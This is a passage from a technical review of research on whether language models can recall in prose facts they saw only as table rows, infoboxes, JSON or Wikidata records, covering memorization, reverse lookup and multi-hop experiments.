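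In their main experiment, they isolated the problem by making a second version of ordinary web text in which every token had a different ID number, as though each word could also be written in another alphabet. They trained small models on both versions, along with paired passages that gave the same text in one version and then the other. The models quickly learned to translate between the versions, but this did not make them better at predicting new text in either one, so they were still learning the same language twice. With eight versions instead of two, the paired passages did eventually help, but in a model with about a billion parameters, they helped only when they made up at least half of the data.

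A model might similarly learn to turn a record into a sentence when both are in its context, but still fail to recall in prose a fact it has seen only as a record. This is a reason for caution about paired examples. However, the second version of the text shared no tokens with the original, whereas a named triple and a sentence share most of their important words.

Capacity may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li got such different results with biographies and questions. At 2 bits per parameter, their model could have stored about 250 million bits. The attributes of 100,000 people take up only about 5 million, so the model had plenty of room to store facts in both forms while it learned to connect them.

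Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether varied text about some people helps a model answer questions about others who have just one biography. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a dataset of 100,000 ordinary people with one shuffled biography each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the ordinary people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. When Llama wrote the biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing confirmed that the model now attached the ordinary people's attributes more directly to their names.

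So a fact that occurs only as a record may not need varied text of its own if the model has learned from other facts to attach values to names. But the benefit depended on similar formatting. It was smaller when the ordinary people's sentences had a fixed order and the celebrities' did not, and when only the ordinary people's biographies repeated the full name in every sentence. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with Wikipedia articles and books, the model learned more English but still did poorly on the questions. A database row differs from a biography far more than two biographies with different sentence orders do, so celebrities described in prose might do little for people who appear only in a table.

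### Models that already know English

All of these models started from random weights. Repetition has a less drastic effect on a pretrained model, which has already read many questions and answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on invented facts, one at a time, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." Some copies trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

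The researchers then asked the model new questions. Some required it to recall the fact, such as what happens to zorvathine below −10 °C. Others required it to apply the fact, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Only the right conclusion counted as correct under strict grading, while lenient grading also counted answers that stated the relevant fact without answering the question.

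Models trained on repeated statements could often state the fact but not draw the right conclusion from it, and their lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict ones. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. But when O'Neill and colleagues spent the same number of steps on 24 different ways of asking for the fact or restating it, the gap shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points. None of those examples showed the fact being applied, so rewording alone produced most of the benefit.

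Accuracy on questions that only asked for the fact stayed high even with repeated statements. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 9.7% that Allen-Zhu and Li found, because Qwen3, like Heinzerling and Inui's RoBERTa, was already pretrained and learned each fact in its own statement, with no birth date or university before the value to serve as a clue.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained models on twenty facts in a row and then tested the first nineteen. With repeated statements, models answered only 1% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% with varied examples. (With another set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.) It would be easy to conclude that varied examples make a fact last longer, but a further experiment points elsewhere. The researchers trained a fact in one of the two ways and then trained ten later facts in one of the two ways:

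| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages are strict scores on the original fact. They depended on how the model learned the later facts, but not clearly on how it had learned the original one. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repeated statements changed the model's weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the change, rather than the lack of variety, could have caused the forgetting. Ordinary pretraining also mixes facts together instead of teaching them one by one, so these retention scores are a weaker guide to records than the tests straight after training.

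The forgotten facts were not completely lost. When a model trained with repeated statements now failed every question about a fact, the original statement typically kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained during training. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model had learned later.

The value of rewording also varies with the conditions of training. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They gave every model the same number of tokens about the documents. Some saw only the originals, repeated. Others also saw nine paraphrases of each document, or versions rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and an online question-and-answer exchange. In the setup closest to normal pretraining,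 the 7-billion-parameter model had these scores on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents:

| Text about the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% |
| Originals only | 37.2% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing here, whereas rewording alone had raised accuracy by over 30 points in the biography experiments. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help more when training batches are small than when they are large, and they offer this as a reason earlier studies disagree. Their material is also harder than a list of birthplaces, and these questions were multiple-choice.

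The rewritten versions helped more, even though they contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals. Training on them alone gave the best multiple-choice score, but the originals worked better for completing sentences worded much like the documents. The advantage of adding rewritten versions grew with model size and was small in the 1-billion-parameter model, so experiments on small models may underestimate how much large models gain from seeing a fact in different forms.

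### From sentences to records

All of these experiments trained models on sentences or longer prose, so applying their results to records is an inference. It is a reasonable one for tables and infoboxes, which resemble the basic biographies. A program that exports a database writes each row in one fixed form, and websites that copy the file usually copy it exactly, so the copies add exposures without adding variation. A row or an infobox also typically gives the subject's name once and then lists several values, often in the same order for every subject. The earlier values could then serve as clues to the later ones, as the birth date and city did in the biographies.

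Uniform wording should not prevent a model from storing the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity partly with a dataset that was much like a database. Every sentence consisted of a phrase like "Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is" and a random string, and only the order of the sentences varied. Models stored these facts at about 2 bits per parameter too.

A triple that stands alone is less comparable to a biography. In "(Maren Tolvik, place of birth, Osterhalm)", no other attribute comes between the name and the value, so the model has to predict Osterhalm almost entirely from the name and the relation. Such a triple is closer to the single statements that O'Neill and colleagues used, and a pretrained model might recall the birthplace without having seen it in several orders. But if the triples are sorted by subject, Tolvik's other facts come just before this one and could again serve as clues.

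A row about Tolvik that appears on a hundred websites is thus more like one biography repeated a hundred times than a hundred different biographies. If the same birthplace also appears in an infobox and a Python dictionary, with different fields around it, the model gets some of the variation that helped in the biography experiments. Those experiments did not test whether changing the layout helps as much as changing the wording.

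## Table rows, infoboxes and database records

A language model reads a table as one long string of text. In a CSV file, the header comes first, followed by the cells of each row from left to right, with commas between them and a line break after each row. Tolvik's row might come from this file:

```
name,birth_year,birthplace,occupation
Pavel Dorrin,1948,Lundwick,baker
...
Maren Tolvik,1961,Osterhalm,hydrologist
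```

The column names occur only once, however long the file is. Models train on windows of limited length, and text outside a window has no effect on the predictions inside it. At about 15 tokens per row, a window of 8,192 tokens would hold the header and only about the first 550 rows. The model would train on later rows without column names such as "birthplace" in the same window.

The model can still learn to expect a town after the second comma, because every earlier row in the window has one there, but it can't learn how the towns relate to the people.

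### One row, cell by cell

What a model learns from a row depends on which parts of the preceding text help it predict each cell.

| Cell to predict | Earlier cells in the row | What could predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Maren Tolvik | none | the row above, or alphabetical order |
| 1961 | name | the name |
| Osterhalm | name, year | the name, perhaps helped by the year |
| hydrologist | name, year, town | the name, or the year and town together |

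The name is available throughout the row, but the model may not need it to predict the last cell. Suppose the table lists 1,000 people, with birth years spread evenly over 80 years and birthplaces over 200 towns. About 94% of them would have a unique combination of birth year and town. The model could then predict "hydrologist" from "1961,Osterhalm" without connecting it to Tolvik, just as the models trained on fixed-order biographies predicted employers from the attributes before them. If so, it would complete the row correctly but fail to answer "What does Maren Tolvik do?" Her birth year comes right after her name, so it should be easier to extract.

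Sorting can create another shortcut. If the file is sorted by birthplace, the rows above Tolvik's probably contain "Osterhalm" too, and the model can copy it from them instead of learning where she was born.

Even if the model associates "Osterhalm" with Tolvik's name, it may not have learned that Osterhalm is her birthplace. It might answer "Osterhalm" to any question about where she did something, because that is the only town in her row. A test on table rows should therefore also ask about places the table doesn't give, such as where she lives, to check whether the model still answers "Osterhalm".

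### Labels beside the values

An infobox repeats the field names for every person:

```
{{Infobox scientist
| name        = Maren Tolvik
| birth_date  = 1961
| birth_place = Osterhalm
| occupation  = hydrologist
}}
```

Here the text just before "Osterhalm" is "birth_place =", so the model can learn the value together with a readable relation. Both appear in the same window unless it happens to break between them. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, usually has the same advantage, because each record in a list repeats its field names. Wikipedia infoboxes also come with paired examples in the articles around them, which a standalone CSV file lacks.

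But the labels don't remove the shortcut through earlier values, because Tolvik's birth date and birthplace still come before her occupation.

### From a value back to a name

In both layouts the name comes before the birthplace, so answering "Who was born in Osterhalm?" requires a reverse lookup, from a value to a name. In one paper in their series about using stored knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether decoder-only models can find a person's name from their attributes.

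They reused their 100,000 invented people, whose biographies all begin with the person's name. They wrote ten kinds of question that asked for a first or full name, given anything from a birth date alone to all six attributes. They then fine-tuned models on such questions about half of the people. On the other half, the models scored close to zero, even when a question gave all six attributes and asked only for one of 400 possible first names.

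Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the first mention of the name. Mixing the questions into the original training did not help. Using five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, with the full name at the start of every sentence, did not help either, although that kind of variation had made ordinary questions easy. The results were the same with up to 5 million people and models about 5.5 times as large.

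They found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4, which could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4's training data is not public.

The order of two attributes can also matter. In biographies that always gave the employer before the city of work, the employer determined the city. Models fine-tuned on both orders named the employer and then the city almost perfectly, but did much worse when they had to name the city first. A model trained on table rows might need to state an earlier cell before it can produce a later one that depends on it.

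Reverse lookups may fail because the model doesn't understand how relations work in reverse, for example that if A is B's father, then B is A's son. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this explanation from the effect of word order in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They generated triples about small groups of invented people, turned each triple into a sentence, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the sentences, so their results concern prose rather than raw records. The text gave each family relationship in both directions for most groups, but for 500 test groups it gave only one, such as "A is the father of B" without "B is the son of A".

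After fine-tuning on questions about the other groups, the best models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?" about the test groups. They must have learned how "father" and "son" are related, because the text never called B a son. But these questions name A and ask for B, which is the order in the training sentence. Accuracy was far lower when a question named B and asked for A, even for symmetric relations such as friendship, where the model has no opposite term to learn. The problem therefore seems to be the order of the names rather than the meaning of the relation.

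Zhu and colleagues wrote people's jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and accuracy on these facts was nearly the same in both directions. A diffusion language model, which does not have to predict text from left to right, also showed almost no gap between directions on family facts. The researchers consider that comparison preliminary and ran most of their experiments only once.

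Their study also suggests roughly how many paired examples a model needs to learn a rule. They prompted models with a statement about new people and asked them to complete its inverse, which requires the rule but no stored facts. With 10,000 training groups, models completed 13.5% of father–son and similar statements when each group had one paragraph, and 95% when each had ten differently worded paragraphs, though this also meant ten times as much text per pass. A small GPT-2 model already pretrained on web text scored 6% before this training, less than 40% after training on 30,000 groups, and about 99% with 50,000. If the link between a column of towns and the word "born" is as hard to learn, a few dozen tables with matching articles won't be enough, though larger models may need fewer examples.

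These results imply that the position of the name column in a table matters. A file that begins `birthplace,name` trains the model to predict Maren Tolvik from Osterhalm. "Who was born in Osterhalm?" is then easier to answer than "Where was Maren Tolvik born?", which requires the reverse lookup. If different files put the columns in different orders, the model may learn both directions.

### Public tables that models can recite

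Models memorize real tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on datasets that students and researchers often use to practise statistics and machine learning. In the header test, they gave the model the beginning of a CSV file and asked it to continue. In the row completion test, they gave it several rows from a random place in the file and asked for the next one. In the feature completion test, they gave it all but one of the values in a row and asked for the missing value, which came from a column with few repeated values. In the final test, they asked only for the first token of the next row.

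Both models passed the header test on all six datasets that had been freely available online before 2021. GPT-4's scores on the row and feature completion tests varied much more:

| Dataset | Next row correct | Missing value correct | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 | passenger's name |
| Iris flowers | 125 of 136 | not tested | none |
| Wines | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 | malic acid |
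| Diabetes patients | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 | hereditary risk score |
| Adult incomes | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | census weight |
| California housing | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 | median income |

For the income and housing data, GPT-4 had apparently memorized only the first rows. Bordt and colleagues note that programmers' notebooks often display these rows, so the model had probably seen them far more often than the rest. Five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had also mostly memorized only the first rows, except in the Iris dataset. On five datasets that were not freely available before 2022, the researchers found no evidence that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had memorized anything. These tests can miss facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce when prompted this way.

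The diabetes results show how a model can associate the values in a row with each other. GPT-4 supplied the missing risk score 97% of the time but the whole next row only 32% of the time. A whole row is harder because every value has to be right, but GPT-4 also got the first token of the next row right only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for simple statistical prediction. It could evidently complete a row when given the other values, but often couldn't recall which row came next. The patients in this file have no names, so a user could ask about one only by listing that patient's other measurements.

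The Titanic file is different because each row begins with a passenger number that goes up by one. This may be why GPT-4 was so good at giving the next row. Allen-Zhu and Li describe how GPT-4 could similarly find the preceding Bible verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number.

GPT-4's success in supplying passengers' names is consistent with the results on reverse lookup. In the file, the name comes after the passenger number, whether the passenger survived, and the class of ticket, so the model could have learned to predict the name from the number. For a model that has seen only this file, a named passenger's age should be easier to recall than whether the passenger survived, because age comes after the name and survival comes before it. Bordt and colleagues did not ask such questions, and a correct answer would prove little because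 so much has been written about the Titanic in prose.

Completing a row is evidence that a model has memorized it, but not that the model can recall the row's facts in prose. The row completion prompt includes the file's layout and the preceding rows. The feature completion prompt is closer to a question because the model has to fill in only one value, but the prompt includes all the other values in the row. A normal question includes only a name and a relation.

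Some evidence suggests that a memorized row can help a model with the same data in another layout. Bordt and colleagues gave models 20 labelled examples and asked them to classify further rows, written in the form "IF Age = 30, WorkClass = Private". Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had memorized the Iris data, identified the species of 99% of the flowers. When the researchers changed the measurements by about 1%, which hardly affects the classification problem, accuracy fell to 92%. The model had probably recognized some of the exact measurements, even though they were no longer in CSV form. However, a standard statistical method scored 97% on Iris, so the task requires little memory. The web also has copies of this dataset in many layouts.

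### Questions after training on JSON

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* They collected 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime, which were too recent for most of the models they tested to know. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the same facts, using a different kind of exercise for each copy: answering questions, filling in blanks, translating sentences from French into English, or converting sentences into JSON. They then asked the models one newly worded question about each fact, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

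| Model | Questions and answers | Blanks | Translation | Text to JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 21% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 40% | 12% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 56% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% | 40% | 14% | 23% |

Most of the models scored between 5% and 10% before fine-tuning. They averaged 20% after the JSON exercise, but improved far more after practice with questions. On a second set of questions, which required using a fact in a broader context, the JSON-trained models averaged about 16% and the question-trained ones about 24%. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models scored higher after all four exercises, but question and fill-in-the-blank exercises still led to higher scores than translation and JSON.

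Jan and colleagues attribute the gap to how deeply each exercise makes the model process the content, but copying is a simpler explanation. In the JSON exercise, the prompt contains the whole fact as a sentence, and the model has to produce a record with the same names and dates, so it can copy them without storing them. The same is largely true of translation. A question or a sentence with a blank leaves out the answer, so the model can reduce its error only by learning it. Training on questions also had the advantage of resembling the test.

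Copying would also explain why the result is weak evidence about JSON records in ordinary training data. A record on a web page doesn't usually come with an instruction and a sentence to convert, so the model has to predict each value from the rest of the record. The JSON in this experiment also included the original sentence alongside the separate fields, so the models never had to learn a fact from fields alone. Some of their correct answers may come from the sentence.

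*Exploring the Impact of Table-to-Text Methods on Augmenting LLM-based Question Answering* (2024) compares four ways of including tables in a specialized training corpus: Markdown tables, sentences made from templates, and text written by two kinds of language model. The Markdown version keeps facts in rows and columns, as a test of recall from tables requires. But the corpus also contains ordinary documents, so a model may have learned a correct answer from those instead.

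A limited search found no clean test of how well models recall in prose facts they have seen only in table rows, infoboxes or JSON. Such a test could train separate copies of a model on the same people's birthplaces, written as rows near a header, rows far from a header, or labelled fields. Some files could put the name first and others last. Without such a test, the expectation that models recall facts more easily from infoboxes than from bare rows is based on how models predict text and on experiments with sentences.

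## Relation labels and identifiers that carry no meaning of their own

Unlike the infobox, the raw Wikidata statement of Tolvik's birthplace, (Q900417203, P19, Q900652118), has only codes. *SKILL* used readable names in its triples, so its results don't apply to statements like this one.

*Best Practices for Implementing FAIR Vocabularies and Ontologies on the Web* (2020) gives two reasons for using codes that carry no meaning of their own. Editors can rename a concept without changing its code, and people who write in different languages can share the same code. The drawback is that readers usually need software to show them the labels.

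A language model has to learn what the codes mean from other text, which should be much easier for relations than for people and places. Wikidata has about 10,000 relations with descriptions, according to *Mind the Labels* (2022), and a common one such as P19 occurs in a great many statements. Wikidata also has roughly 100 million codes for people, places and other items, many of which probably occur in very few documents.

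### A placeholder instead of the relation

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested records with readable names and an unreadable relation. They used GPT-4 to invent 100 subjects for each of five relations and gave each subject one object. The relations were a book's author, a country's capital, a person's school, a person's mother, and a thing's category. For each relation, they added a new token with random initial values to the vocabulary of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then trained the model on short lines containing a subject, this placeholder token and an object, for example "Gene Finley", the placeholder for "mother", then "Cody Ross".

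After 20 passes, the model could complete all the records. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 facts per relation, using one ordinary wording per relation (for books, "The author of [title] is"). They tested it with ten other wordings, such as "Who wrote [title]", and counted a response as correct if the right name appeared in the first 50 tokens. Average accuracy was 36% before fine-tuning and 76% after.

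Wu and colleagues describe the 76% as accuracy on unseen facts, but their appendix gives the same score for all 100 facts per relation, including the 50 used in fine-tuning. If the appendix is right, accuracy on the held-out facts alone could be as low as 53%. But when they fine-tuned the model on only ten facts per relation, in ten wordings each, it scored 89% on all 100 facts, so it must have correctly answered at least 87% of the questions about the 90 held-out facts.

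Fine-tuning on even one fact in one wording could be enough for a model to answer questions worded differently. After eight passes over a single book and its author, the model answered 76% of reworded questions about authors. Llama 2 7B reached 81% in a similar test, but took 29 passes.

The model also did better when it had memorized the records more thoroughly. These are the results for authors, after one pass of fine-tuning on 50 facts in one wording:

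| Passes over the records | Records completed before fine-tuning | Questions in new wordings answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Accuracy on questions rose by nine points between six and ten passes, even though the model could already complete every record. Repetition therefore made these facts easier to extract, whereas repeating a fixed biography hundreds of times did not make its facts easier to extract.

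Training on sentences in one wording worked less well than training on records followed by a little practice. When Wu and colleagues trained the model directly on all the facts in one ordinary wording, it answered at most 55% of questions in new wordings. With ten wordings, it answered 91%. The comparison with records doesn't isolate the effect of the facts' form, because the models trained on records also saw half of the facts in a second form.

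The researchers then took a model that had already learned what the placeholders meant and trained it on 100 new records per relation that used the same placeholders. It gave the right objects high probability when asked in ordinary wording, without further fine-tuning on questions. This may be the most relevant result for Wikidata, because a model that has learned from other text that P19 means "place of birth" might be able to use a new record containing "Maren Tolvik", "P19" and "Osterhalm" straight away.

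That extrapolates from five relations to thousands. Each placeholder was also a single new token used for nothing else, whereas a tokenizer may split P19 into pieces that also occur in P190 and P219. Rare relation codes would be harder to learn than common ones because the model would see them used and explained less often.

### When each subject has only one fact

Wu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random seeds and tried several kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right object:

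| Prompt | After memorizing the records | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and placeholder | 100% | 99% |
| Subject alone | 100% | 97% |
| The wording used in fine-tuning | 52% | 95% |
| Ten other wordings | 38% | 75% |
| Subject followed by small talk | 3% | 26% |

The model produced the right object when given only the subject, but the probability it gave to the object immediately after the subject was close to zero. It probably continued with the placeholder and then the object, as in the record, and the scoring rule accepted this. Some of the 38% before fine-tuning could also come from the model repeating the record instead of answering the question.

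Results on other measures are less favorable. When the model had to choose from about 100 possible answers, its accuracy in new wordings rose from 35% to 57%. The probability of the right object coming immediately after the prompt rose from almost zero to about 0.18. This probably understates the model's recall, because a model can start its answer with "The author is" and still be correct. All three measures improved substantially, so fine-tuning clearly helped, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

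Wu and colleagues included small-talk prompts as a control, giving the subject's name and then asking about the weather, weekend plans or a favourite colour. They expected the model to do little better than chance, but after fine-tuning the right object appeared in 26% of its responses. They suggest this may be a side effect of fine-tuning or of memorization. The model had evidently become more likely to produce a subject's stored object even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

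Since each subject had only one object, a model could answer every test question correctly by giving that object, without understanding the question. A better control would ask about another relation, such as who Gene Finley's father is. In Wikidata, Maren Tolvik might have a place of birth (P19), a place of death (P20) and a school (P69). The model would have to match the question to the right code, and these experiments don't test whether it can.

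The researchers' experiment on misuse also suggests that the model can learn a relation only loosely. They trained the model to memorize 100 pairs in ordinary wording, such as "A is the mother of B", and then fine-tuned it on 50 of them in harmful wording, such as "A is abusing B". The model falsely applied the harmful relation to the other 50 pairs as well, while still answering the original questions correctly.

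In another control, each subject still had only one object, but the model memorized the two with nothing between them. Fine-tuning on 50 pairs then brought no improvement on new wordings, so having a single object per subject was not enough. Wu and colleagues conclude that the placeholder acts as an anchor to which fine-tuning can attach a meaning. But removing it also removed the boundary between the names, and "Gene Finley Cody Ross" looks like one long name. Memorizing the pairs with a comma between them would show whether the model needs a token for the relation or just a separator. It would also test the case of very simple CSV files, where only a comma separates a name from a value.

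The researchers also compared the model's internal representations of different prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between a subject followed by its placeholder and the ten new wordings from 0.58 to 0.71, while the similarity to small talk stayed at 0.50. This fits the idea that the model came to treat the placeholder like the ordinary wording of the relation. However, the similarity to the wording used in fine-tuning was already 0.87 before the model could have learned what the placeholder meant, and rose only to 0.90. Some of the similarity must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the model has to predict a name after both prompts.

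### Why memorized biographies were harder to use

Practice with questions about 50,000 people barely helped the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on fixed biographies, but practice on one book was enough in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The two sets of experiments differ in whether the model had already learned English and in what came between the subject and the value.

| | Value straight after the name | Value after other attributes |
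|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | 33% (birth dates in biographies) | about 5% on average (the other five attributes) |
| Pretrained model | about 75% (placeholder records) | similar failure reported, no comparable figure |

The first row comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. The much higher score for birth dates suggests that position matters, especially because a full date is harder to guess than most of the other attributes.

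But a value next to its name is not always easy to extract, as the 33% score on birth dates shows. The models trained from scratch had to learn to answer questions during fine-tuning, while Qwen2.5 had already been trained on many questions about authors and capitals. The scores also aren't fully comparable, since Allen-Zhu and Li required an exact answer and Wu and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right name.

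Pretraining doesn't seem to be sufficient either. Allen-Zhu and Li note that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed their results on the pretrained model Llama-7B. The most likely explanation is that both conditions help. The model can use its existing knowledge of questions, but it must also have associated the value with the subject. The earlier experiments on pretrained models support this, as RoBERTa and Qwen3 learned isolated statements and could then extract them with a little practice, or sometimes none.

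This explanation is an inference, because no single experiment varied both conditions. The experiments also differed in scale, with one using 500 facts and the other 600,000. A direct test could give each subject in Wu and colleagues' data six objects, each with its own placeholder, and put them either on one line in a fixed order or on six separate lines. If the explanation is right, the later objects on the shared line should be much harder to extract than the same objects on their own lines.

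### Codes for people and places

A placeholder for a relation leaves the subject's name in the record, where the model can connect it with the name in a question. A code for the subject breaks that connection. Suppose the training data contain these records:

```
(Q900417203, label, Maren Tolvik)
(P19, label, place of birth)
(Q900417203, P19, Q900652118)
(Q900652118, label, Osterhalm)
```

To answer "Where was Maren Tolvik born?", the model has to get from her name to Q900417203, then from that code and P19 to Q900652118, and then from Q900652118 to Osterhalm. It can learn the meaning of P19 once and use it for everyone, but it has to learn Tolvik's code separately.

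The direction of the label records causes another problem. The first line trains a decoder-only model to predict Tolvik's name from her code, but the question requires the code from the name. This is a reverse lookup, the task on which the biography models scored close to zero. For the "mother" relation, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 reversed facts and raised accuracy on the other 50 from zero to 26%, still far below their results in the forward direction. A web page that gives the name before the code would avoid the problem.

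*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could give a concept's code when shown its label. The concepts came from Wikidata and three biomedical databases, including the Gene Ontology, in which "kidney development" is GO:0001822. Such a code is practically impossible to work out from the label, so a correct answer is good evidence of memory.

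All the models had memorized only a small fraction of the codes. GPT-4 did best, and newer models may well do better. Accuracy was strongly correlated with how often a label and its code appear together on the web, from which Bombieri and colleagues infer that the models learned the codes mainly from text that mentions them rather than from the databases. The correlation doesn't prove this, because popular concepts also tend to occur in more copies of structured data. Either way, a model is least likely to have learned the codes of obscure people.

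Names can be ambiguous too. *GETT-QA* (2023) points out that Wikidata items Q76 and Q47513588 both have the label "Barack Obama". A model that knows both codes still has to choose the one the question is about.

The same difficulty arises in systems that translate questions into database queries. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (2025) observes that a model can produce Wikidata codes only from memory. The system it describes therefore has the model write labels and then replaces them with codes from an external store, which a model recalling facts in prose does not have.

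One of the translation tests by Wu and colleagues also suggests that facts stay attached to the name used in training. After fine-tuning in English, their model could answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese if the names stayed the same, but it could no longer recall the facts when the researchers translated the names too. This is a harsher test than changing the subject alone, because translating the objects would also have changed the expected answers.

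### Joining two stored facts

A model that has learned a code's label and a fact recorded under that code still has to combine them. Wu and colleagues tested a similar two-step task with ordinary sentences. They trained a model on 100 facts of the form "A is the mother of B", then on those facts plus 100 of the form "B is educated at C". No training example contained both A and C. They then had the model complete "The child of A is educated at".

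Accuracy was 14% when the model had not first memorized the mothers, and it stayed at 14% after 5, 10 or 15 passes over them. It rose to 36% only in the 20-pass condition. Multiple-choice accuracy reached only 16%. When the prompt contained both facts, the model answered 95% of the questions correctly, so it understood the task but mostly failed to combine facts from memory. These results give a rough idea of how well a small model might join a label to a fact, although none of the names were codes.

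Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found an even larger difficulty. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the 693 couples, they also trained the models on the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the remaining couples, the models could answer the separate questions but did no better than chance on the combined one when they had to answer immediately.

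The same models did well when they wrote out the intermediate step, naming the spouse before the city. They could also answer without this step if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or they had learned one of them during pretraining. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that failures to combine newly taught facts may partly reflect the artificial setup. Label records and fact records in a pretraining corpus might therefore be easier to combine than two facts added by fine-tuning.

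In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on questions and answers made from biomedical and academic databases. The models memorized at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two of them. The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of the first entity from one layer to another while it processed the question. With the most effective choice of layers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50%, compared with 19% when the copied representation came from an unrelated fact. The model had evidently stored useful information that its normal processing didn't bring to the layer where it was needed. Asking the model to reason in writing raised accuracy to 39%.

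A definition that links two names can work like a label record. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), models fine-tuned on definitions of aliases answered questions about the aliased entities better than a baseline did. But those questions used the alias, whereas a question about Tolvik uses her ordinary name and the fact that answers it is recorded under her code.

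The layout of the records could matter. Wikidata's JSON files put an item's labels and statements in the same record, so "Maren Tolvik" and "Q900652118" would appear in one document. A model could learn to associate her name directly with the code for her birthplace if both fall within the same training window. It would then need only the label for that code, which it might already know if the place were London instead of Osterhalm. If a file listed labels separately from statements, the model would have to make every connection in the chain. Written reasoning could help with the later steps, but the model would first have to recall Tolvik's code from her name.

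## Reaching a stored fact through a different form of request

A record with ordinary names avoids the problem of codes, but the model still has to recall the value after words that never preceded it in training. Jang and colleagues separated this step from learning the fact. They trained two models in the same way on new capitals, all written as statements. Only the model that had earlier seen other capitals in five forms could also give the new ones as list entries.

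### Eight requests for the same capital

The five forms were a statement ("The capital of A is B"), a label with a value ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short exchange between a user and an assistant, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). The other model's training text was the same length but gave the earlier capitals only as statements. Both models started from Pythia-410M, an open pretrained 410-million-parameter model. In the second stage, each new capital appeared about eleven times, scattered among sentences from Wikipedia.

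The researchers tested 300 of the new capitals with eight requests and averaged the results of eight training runs. An answer counted as correct if it began with the right capital.

| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
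| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |

The statement-only model failed on every request that ended in a colon. Its score on list entries stayed at 0.000 in every run, even after training four times as long on the new capitals.

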